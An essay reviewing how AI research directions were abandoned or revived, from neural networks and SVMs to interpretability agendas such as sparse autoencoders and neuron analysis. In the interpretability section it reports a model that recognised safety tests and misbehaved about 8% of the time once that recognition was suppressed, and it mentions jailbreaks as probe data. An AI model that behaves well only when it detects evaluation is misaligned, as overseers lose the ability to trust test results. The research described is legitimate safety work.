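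Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually learned to program in LISP or Prolog, which suited logic but were awkward for neural networks. Several special-purpose machines of the period, like those of the Fifth Generation project, were also better suited to logic programs. Hooker argues that this helps explain why symbolic AI stayed popular for so long. She gives capsule networks as a more recent example of how the available tools affect which ideas succeed.

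Hooker's account of neural networks slightly overstates the role of hardware. The networks also needed large image collections and simpler units, which graphics cards did not provide. Hooker herself says that a breakthrough usually needs several things in place at once. She also doubted in 2020 that making neural networks bigger would keep producing worthwhile gains, and the progress since then is evidence against her view.

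### The bitter lesson

In 2019, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton drew a different conclusion from the same history. His "bitter lesson" is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and that they beat methods built on researchers' own knowledge of the subject. The lesson is bitter because building in knowledge is satisfying and helps at first, but general methods overtake it as computers get faster.

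*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) applies the lesson to machine translation. In 2005 Franz Och of Google showed a workshop that the accuracy of Google's system rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of its training text, up to more than a trillion words. The system relied on counts of short word sequences and used no grammar rules. The results visibly shook the audience. Academic researchers then added syntax and meaning to such systems, often with good results on small datasets. Google tested the promising ideas at full scale, but its system was still essentially a table of phrases when the company retired it about ten years later.

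Sutton's bitter lesson explains why grammar-based translation lost, but no one could have used it to predict that neural networks would then replace phrase tables, because both methods were general and improved with more data and computing power. Someone applying the lesson in 2010 could have used it to defend phrase tables. The hardware lottery explains when neural networks won. Researchers had proposed the basic design of the neural systems in 1997 and had tried neural networks in translation by 2006, but the approach took off only when graphics cards became powerful enough. Within about two years it dominated the annual translation contests.

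### Lucky in its hardware, or better?

Hooker and Sutton agree that computing strongly affects which ideas succeed, and that a test on today's machines can badly misjudge an idea. Sutton's argument implies that the winning method was better because it could turn more computing power into better results, while Hooker's implies that another method might have won on different chips and that the field may have wrongly abandoned it.

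Counting arithmetic operations as well as time can separate the two explanations. Suppose a method needs a quarter of the operations its rival does, but existing chips perform them at a twentieth of the speed. The method takes five times as long, though it would take a quarter of the time on a chip that suited both equally. If a method needs more operations than its rival, the chip doesn't explain why it lost.

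Another test is whether the winner's lead grows with scale. Unsuitable hardware slows a method by a roughly constant factor, whereas a real difference in how well two methods use computing power gets larger. The crossing scaling curves of the LSTM and the transformer measure computation in operations, so chip speed doesn't affect them, and the transformer's lead still grows. For language, this is good evidence for Sutton's side, though researchers' greater experience with transformers may explain some of the difference.

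The support vector machine's defeat also looks like more than bad luck. The standard kernel version compares training examples in pairs. Going from 60,000 handwritten digits to the 1.2 million images of ImageNet means 20 times as many examples but 400 times as many pairs, while a neural network of fixed size needs only about 20 times as much work to process every image once. Graphics cards can speed up both calculations, but they don't change those ratios. The role of luck is still unsettled, though, because a method that Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht published in 2007 avoids most of the pairwise work.

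Image recognition provides better evidence for Hooker's view. Transformers overtook convolutional networks in this field in the early 2020s, but Fishman and Hancox-Li cite work that added some of the newer design improvements to convolutional networks and made them competitive with transformers on large image datasets. Part of the transformers' lead had therefore come from engineering that would have helped either method.

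Which methods benefit from more computing power also depends on the kind of computing. A chip that did one calculation at a time, but a thousand times faster, would have helped recurrent networks far more than the graphics card did. But the industry also had a technical reason to move to parallel chips. As Saphra and colleagues explain, shrinking transistors stopped bringing the usual savings in power, so manufacturers turned to doing more calculations at once. It was lucky for neural networks that video game sales funded parallel hardware so early, but chip makers would probably have moved to it eventually.

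### Whose idea of better?

All these tests assume that researchers agree on what a method is for. Dotan and Milli argue that the rise of deep learning also changed the standard people judged it by. Neural networks had won four other image competitions in the 16 months before AlexNet's victory at ImageNet, but those wins had much less effect. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet mattered more partly because of its size. The main earlier competition had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010, compared with ImageNet's 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images. After 2012, success came to mean doing well with huge amounts of data and computing power, the conditions that suit neural networks best.

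That standard favours some interests over others. Expensive training gives large companies an advantage over universities and poorer countries, and it uses a lot of energy. Collecting large amounts of data about people threatens their privacy. Dotan and Milli conclude that researchers who rank methods by accuracy alone, with no limit on resources, are making a political choice even if they don't notice it.

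Dotan and Milli are right that choosing a standard involves values, but once people agree on one, such as accuracy on a million photographs, the result is a fact that supporters of any method can check. Neural networks have also succeeded by standards their critics chose. In 2020 Dotan and Milli listed logical reasoning as a weak area for neural networks, which is largely no longer true of recent reasoning models.

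The argument does affect which abandonments count as mistakes. A hospital with 300 patient records and a duty to explain its decisions might have gained a great deal from another decade of work on Bayesian networks or decision trees, even if those methods would never have come close to winning on ImageNet.

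## Tests of whether success can be forecast

Researchers who drop a direction are in effect predicting that it isn't worth more work, but they seldom state the prediction in a form that can be checked later. Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik of Bell Labs did so on 14 March 1995, when support vector machines were starting to displace neural networks. They signed two bets, each for a fancy dinner, with Yann LeCun as the witness.

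### Two bets for dinner

Jackel, who headed the group that worked on neural networks, bet that by March 2000 people would understand in quantitative terms, with clear conditions and bounds, why large networks trained on large datasets worked as well as they did. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't and, according to Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, added the condition that he would still win if he worked out the theory himself. In the second bet, Vapnik predicted that by March 2005 "no one in his right mind" would use neural networks "essentially like those used in 1995".

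Each man lost the bet he had proposed. Nobody had the theory by 2000, and sensible people were still using such networks to read cheques in 2005. Vapnik's wording was too strong, since a single sensible user was enough to make him lose. He would have won a bet that most machine learning researchers would have moved to other methods by 2005, but he underestimated the networks' potential.

The question that turned out to matter most was whether neural networks would overtake support vector machines once they had far more data and computing power, and neither bet addressed it. Hinton argued in 2012 that the computers of the 1990s had been thousands of times too slow and the labelled datasets hundreds of times too small, so the obstacle was practical and had little to do with theory. He had hindsight and was on the winning side, but the amount of computation AlexNet needed supports his explanation.

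### Whether and when

A forecaster can be right that a direction will work and still be wrong by decades about when. If the computing power that a laboratory can afford doubles every 18 months, a method that needs 1,000 times more than the laboratory has must wait about 15 years, and one that needs a million times more must wait about 30. Suppose someone in 1995 was certain that neural networks would succeed, but knew only that they needed between 1,000 and a million times more computing power. That person could have predicted success in any year from 2010 to 2025, which is too wide a range to help a doctoral student choose a topic.

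Marvin Minsky had the same difficulty in the 1950s. In an interview quoted in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024), he recalls hoping that a big enough random network might, by luck, learn to picture things. He eventually decided that either the idea was bad or it would take "thousands or millions of neurons", and that he couldn't afford to build such a machine. The second possibility was roughly right, but he had no way to tell, and stopping was sensible in either case.

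Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, gave up on neural networks faster. After hearing Hinton speak at Berkeley in about 1981, Norvig and some fellow students wrote one from scratch. It learned the exclusive-or function, but on their first real problem it hadn't converged after running overnight and through the next day, so they went back to symbolic methods.

Hinton misread an early failure too. By his account, he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams worked out backpropagation in 1981, got poor results on the first task they tried, and dropped it. He went back to it in 1985, and it worked pretty well. Computers had improved only perhaps sixfold by then, so the choice of first task probably contributed more to the delay than hardware did.

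### Recent verdicts of "dead end"

Large language models are the most prominent research direction that researchers now call a dead end. In March 2025, AAAI, a leading scientific society for AI, published a report on the future of the field by a panel of experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes the accompanying survey of 475 people, of whom 67% were academics and 53% were North American. In the best-known result, which *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* also highlights, 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

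Three famous researchers have made more specific predictions, mostly in talks and interviews.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | none |
| LeCun, March 2023 | Models that write one token after another can't stay correct over long answers | none |
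| Ilya Sutskever, December 2024 | "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" | none |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Nobody in their right mind will use language models as the central component of an AI system | within five years |
| AAAI respondents, March 2025 | Scaling current approaches is unlikely to achieve AGI | none |
| Richard Sutton, September 2025 | Systems that learn from their own experience will overtake language models | none |

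LeCun's prediction about the table failed within a year, when ChatGPT could answer such questions. His 2023 prediction included a formula. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1% and n is 10,000, that probability is about 1 in 22,000.

Results from reasoning models have refuted LeCun's formula, which assumes that an answer never recovers from a wrong token. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning brought a base model to 71% on the AIME. By the formula, a 10,000-token answer could be right that often only if fewer than one token in 29,000 were wrong. Models make many more mistakes than that, but they often notice and correct them. OpenAI's models still write one token after another, and in October 2026 they proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991,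 as OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

LeCun's prediction of January 2025 is still open. He used almost the same words as Vapnik, whose bet he had witnessed thirty years earlier, but added the qualification about the central component. That makes the prediction harder to refute by pointing to a single user, but it also leaves more room to dispute the outcome. With three years left, the strongest public systems are still built around language models.

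Sutskever made his prediction at NeurIPS, in a talk accepting an award for his 2014 paper on translation with LSTMs. He argued that computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet" of text to learn from. Many people took him to mean that pretraining could produce no further gains.

Pretraining was still improving models in 2026. That November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which recorded how well its base models had predicted unseen text from the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the research organisation METR used these figures to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. The acceleration may be smaller for other kinds of text, but the loss would not have fallen this way if pretraining had stopped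 working.

The words "as we know it" allow a narrower claim, that feeding more web text to bigger models would stop being the main source of progress, and that claim may well be right. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Even so, anyone who stopped working on pretraining because of Sutskever's talk left shortly before its fastest progress in years.

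Sutton made a separate complaint, including to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that language models don't learn from experience. He expected a method that does to replace them. New proofs by language models don't refute this, because he was predicting a better method rather than a limit to this one. He could even claim some credit for the proofs, since reinforcement learning is the part of the models' training closest to what he recommends. But because his forecast has no date and can be reconciled with language models' successes, it is not much use for deciding what to work on.

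The AAAI result has similar problems. The Decoder's headline is about language models, but the question covered all current approaches, and it is debatable whether the reinforcement learning of 2026 counts as an early-2025 approach. The panel pointed to weaknesses in long-term planning and in learning continuously. Agents have since improved at long tasks, at least. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This makes the majority's view look less safe but doesn't refute it, because the majority called success unlikely without giving a date, and such a forecast can't be shown wrong until somebody succeeds.

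### Forecasts with numbers and dates

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters were the furthest off, though superforecasters have excellent records on general questions. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 94% by September.

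These misses are not fully independent, because nearly all the questions depend on how fast AI advances overall, and one unexpectedly fast period can push most of the answers in the same direction. The company leaders may have had inside knowledge, or they may always be optimistic and happened to be scored in a year of fast progress. Still, most forecasters predicted the direction of change correctly but badly misjudged its speed, as an expert on neural networks might have in 1995.

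### Picking the better of two ideas

Forecasts about whole research directions are rare and slow to resolve, so researchers have started to test a smaller skill they call research taste. This is the ability to choose worthwhile ideas and experiments before the results are in.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) tested forecasting on pairs of ideas, using ideas and results from published papers. Each example gave a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards, and the forecaster had to predict which would score better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs, let it look up earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs from papers published after its training data ended.

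The system picked the winner 77% of the time. Leading models not trained for the task, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with the same paper-search tool. On a smaller set of pairs about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time and the system 64.4%. Those percentages match 22 and 29 correct answers out of 45, and two equally good forecasters would differ by that much about one time in seven. The test is therefore decent evidence that experts find this very hard, but weaker evidence that the system is better at it.

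A predictor trained on published results also learns the biases in how papers compare methods. Where baselines are weak, predicting that the new method wins will usually match the paper's result but will be a poor guide to which method is better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which trains much smaller models for a similar task, takes its results from public leaderboards and so has the same weakness. Wen's system also did better than chance on unpublished projects, with 63.6% correct, which is reassuring, though the drop from 77% is large.

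In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang checked expert ratings of research ideas by having the ideas carried out. In an earlier study by Si's group, experts who didn't know where the ideas came from had rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For the new study, they randomly assigned ideas of both kinds to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. Other experts then rated the finished work, again without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed the idea.

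The ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the model's lead disappeared. Random noise in the first ratings would have affected both kinds of idea alike, so the experts had systematically overrated the model's ideas. Conference reviewers see results as well as ideas, but a funder deciding on a proposal has to judge the idea without results, as Si's first group of raters did.

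### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), is the most direct comparison of people and models. They wrote eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A researcher, human or AI, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, writes the code and reports the results, so that researchers get no credit for programming. Each attempt can use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours, within 120 hours of real time.

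The score, called a multiplier, is a ratio of computing time. If a human expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a result that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is a strong result, because comparing a model's average run with the best human attempt favours the humans. However, the model's lead varied enormously between problems. The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert.

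The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only about every 15 months. So models have improved much faster at reaching a good solution quickly than at finding a better one.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested for originality by having a language model compare 540 final submissions by AI systems with the existing literature. It found no new components in any of them. Most followed a known recipe or combined published parts. The human submissions had no new components either; 20% followed a recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified a published part. With 40 hours of computing and a clear target, combining known parts may be the best strategy, so the test can't show that either group is incapable of invention.

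People were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. The same failure to account for noise produced a lot of false progress in published comparisons.

In another test, models predicted the score of an experiment from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, while randomness in training and scoring alone would produce about 0.21. The best models closed half of that gap, so their error was still roughly twice the unavoidable amount. Their forecasts can't yet replace running the experiment,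 even one step ahead on small problems.

Most of TasteVal's problems are also tidier than real research, because the researcher gets a reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems the drop could be chance, but it is consistent with the results when Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

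The results from TasteVal and Epoch are compatible. A model that gets a trustworthy score every few hours can use the score to find out whether its first idea was good, but Epoch's research tasks required the model to make that judgment itself.

### From the next experiment to the next decade

Scores are even less useful for choosing a research direction. Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, and there are several reasons to doubt that skill at experiments implies this ability.

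One limitation of TasteVal is that every experiment uses the same chip and the same budget, while the success of a research direction often depends on how those change. Even a perfect version of the 1998 comparison on handwritten digits would not have predicted the graphics cards and image collections that later determined which methods succeeded. An evaluator who rewards the fastest progress within 40 hours may also favour researchers who avoid methods that work well only at larger scale.

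People also get very little practice at long forecasts. A researcher who makes one serious judgment about a direction every ten years will see perhaps four resolved in a career. Someone guessing at random would get at least three of the four right 31% of the time. Distinguishing a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from a guesser takes about 40 independent outcomes by the usual standards of evidence. By comparison, Wen's group could test their system on 1,585 outcomes.

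Training a model on past research only partly solves this. Published papers contain thousands of comparisons between methods that people were actively working on, but hardly any between a popular method and an abandoned one. In the papers of 2000 to 2010, a system would have found only examples where neural networks lost or did not appear at all, which would have been good grounds for predicting that they would keep losing.

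The careers of the people in these bets also suggest that someone can have one of the two skills without the other. Vapnik invented one of the best methods of the 1990s but misjudged its main rival. Hinton was right about neural networks for decades, but he dropped backpropagation after one disappointing task and later spent years on capsule networks. These are only two people, and Hinton is famous partly because his long-range forecast came true. Douglas Lenat was as confident in his work on common sense and as persistent, and in 1995 neither he nor Hinton had a record of long-range forecasts that could have helped a funder choose between them.

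## What the record implies for choosing AI safety agendas

An AI safety agenda is a research direction aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by deceiving the people who run them. People choosing among agendas know about as little about the odds of success as funders in 1995 knew about the odds for neural networks and Cyc. They may also face a deadline, because a method that works only after dangerous systems arrive is too late. The field is young, but it has already dropped several agendas and revived at least one idea.

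### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal numbers. If they fully succeeded, they might catch a model planning something that never appears in its answers. The neuron is the obvious place to start. For each token, a neuron in a language model produces one number, its activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by this activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input.

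Many neurons seemed to represent several concepts. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns, each spread across several neurons.

Two neurons can store three concepts this way, as the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To detect a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's two numbers and adds the results. If only the first concept is present, the totals are 1 for the first and −0.5 for each of the others, and setting negative totals to zero leaves only the first. If all three are present, the patterns cancel out, so the scheme works only when most concepts are absent most of the time. Either neuron would be hard to interpret alone,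 because the first responds to all three concepts and the second to two.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that tries to recover the patterns. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f, whose entries are called latents, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the latents). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. In the example above, an SAE with three latents could learn the three patterns, with each latent standing for one concept.

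Anthropic used this method in 2023 to split 512 neurons of a small language model into more than 4,000 latents, most of which people could label. The announcement of the resulting paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, described the next obstacle as "engineering rather than science", and many people believed it. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says this kind of interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

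### Google DeepMind's negative results

Nanda's team had put much of its effort into SAEs and wanted to know whether they were useful. The team could not check the latents directly because nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model. It reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025.

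The team chose to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to do better on the new prompts, because it would be less able to fit accidental features of the training data.

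Instead, a probe that used one SAE latent could not fit the training set. Probes that used about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to test whether useful information had been lost. Each score below is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

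| What the probe reads | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kind | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Reconstruction by the original SAE | 0.001 lower | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Reconstruction by an SAE retrained on chats | 0.001 lower | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |

A drop of 0.048 means the probe ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. The loss hardly shows on familiar prompts, so an ordinary test would have missed it.

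The SAE did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of its most useful latents detected question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team fixed this, which also helped the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues gave SAEs a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them, partly because other groups had found similarly poor results when using SAEs to probe models, steer them and remove knowledge from them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes promising results that repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline, much as in recommender systems. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tested SAEs on artificial data with known concepts. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the concepts, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the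 data. For two years, researchers had mostly compared SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations, which was a weak indicator of whether SAEs met their goal.

The move away from SAEs was well handled, but it doesn't prove that they are a dead end. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no such simple concept. They also wrote that it is extremely hard to distinguish fundamental problems from fixable ones. Their rule that a good method should already do something new is risky because a method that becomes useful only at larger scale would fail it.

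*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) makes the best defence of SAEs, and it accepts the negative results. It argues that SAEs may be worse than other tools for acting on a concept that researchers already have in mind, but are especially good for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a concept nobody has labelled. The question-mark latent fits this argument, although other researchers have used simpler methods to find similar faults in datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also considers it reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious kind of SAE, as long as nobody confuses this with believing that current SAEs work well.

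### From full understanding to useful tasks

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks a task that it can score today and that stands in for a real safety problem, then tries the simplest methods first. Curiosity-driven projects can run for about two weeks before the researchers have to find such a task. The team says it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring SAEs on reconstruction.

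Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misbehaviour on existing safety tests because it often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers found a pattern of activations associated with this recognition by comparing a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs had not produced a better pattern, despite years of work.

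*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the new approach, by requiring interpretability to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, favors work that can beat them over work that may better help people understand the model. In the Alignment Forum replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher argued that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their work would be useful, and would have been hindered by having to show results within ten years. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements. Machine learning has examples to support both views. Klopf had no useful task in sight when he went looking for pleasure-seeking neurons, yet his search led to modern reinforcement learning. Lenat's theory was equally ambitious and led to forty years of entering knowledge by hand.

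### Back to neurons

Meanwhile, researchers were returning to analysing models through their neurons, an approach they had given up in favour of SAEs. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described with as few active neurons as SAE latents. Neurons need no extra training, so they were another simple baseline that few people had tested properly.

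In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much bolder claim. Cammarata had helped find the original evidence for superposition in image networks, and now says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the team misread it. In 2019 they had found a car detector that seemed to store its signal across several unrelated dog neurons. But no later neuron uses that combination, and to Cammarata's knowledge nobody has published a second example. The last layer of the same network had looked hopelessly mixed. When Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

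Estimates for language models have moved just as far. In 2023 the median neuron in Anthropic's small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

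Some of the change comes from what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A rater who saw only the final examples might call this a mixture of jobs, but anyone who had seen it develop would not. Cammarata first suggested this kind of development in a subsection of a 2021 paper, and says people forgot it. The 90% estimate depends on such judgments, and Cammarata presents it as a rough guide.

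Two other studies used stricter measures. One, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given the description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The paper acknowledges that some neurons do mix meanings.

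In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what triggers a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron fires on questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

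The strongest reply so far is that a small share of a large model's neurons is still a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An investigator may be able to interpret each of those neurons and still not understand what they do together. Goodfire's own test left out a part of the Qwen model that is always on, and with that part included, the test kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 8%. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to their unpublished designs.

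Neurons also have to pass the test that SAEs failed. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steer a model about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models, the kind of discovery for which Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs.

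If Cammarata is right about the old evidence, researchers were wrong to abandon neurons, and did so partly because they misread one example. If newer models have cleaner neurons, or if studying neurons is too tedious without AI agents, abandoning them was reasonable at the time. Either way, researchers returned to neurons within a few years, much sooner than the field returned to neural networks. It is too early to call the revival a success, because the 2026 claims about neurons are similar in tone to the 2023 claims about SAEs. SAEs also looked excellent until somebody compared them with a linear probe.

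On 3 December 2026, ten days after Shone and Dunlap's posts, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's main interpretability team had moved away from its long-term plan to break models down completely. The team now favours work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write will catch less. Two of the best-known teams have now left full reverse engineering, one of them just as the evidence for it was improving. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency rather than whether the research can succeed.

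### MIRI's change of course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, was known for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason, plan and think about itself. In 2017 it moved much of its effort to a new, mostly private programme. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, the programme sought "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and ways to build thought processes that people could see into. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later its director, Nate Soares, said the programme had "largely failed". MIRI explained this to mean that neither he nor its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in the programme to keep it as their main work.

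MIRI gave up the work after three years, which is fast, and has been frank about doing so. In a later update, it wrote that it should drop any old strategy that turns out to be wrong and move on. But as with Cyc, secrecy meant that outsiders learned little about why the ideas failed, and the only measure of failure was two people's confidence.

In 2024 MIRI judged it very unlikely that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority, hoping that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. This judgment was about speed, and a research direction that is worth pursuing over fifty years may be no use to someone who expects to have only five.

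The programme that failed was separate from agent foundations, though people often describe these events as the end of agent foundations. MIRI's favourite public work of 2020 was in that older tradition. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent with a table. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is something its surroundings could do, and each entry is the world that results. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with an agent whose theories are all too simple to be exactly true. The agent plans for the worst case among a set of probability distributions.

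Garrabrant and others left MIRI in 2024 to continue their work independently. Theoretical work also continues in places such as the Iliad Fellowship. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026), written there, argues that researchers still lack a clear idea of what counts as one computation inside a network. The field is small but still active, much like neural network research in 2000. Lenat's project was also small and still active by then, so a field's survival at this size is not evidence that it is promising.

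### Saliency maps

Researchers have been much slower to abandon saliency maps, an older way of explaining a network's decisions. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to the network's answer. The simplest kind calculates how much the score for a label such as "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a simple test of saliency maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer after another, and redrew the maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change completely when the learning is gone. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a popular method, changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, another popular method, stayed almost the same because that method mostly traces the edges of objects.

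Saliency maps remain common, especially in papers on medical images. This is partly reasonable, because Grad-CAM passed the check. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld also argued in 2021 that some of the failures came from the tasks Adebayo's team chose. But passing shows only that a map depends on the network, and such a map can still mislead a doctor. In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared how well seven methods and radiologists marked disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven were significantly worse than the radiologists.

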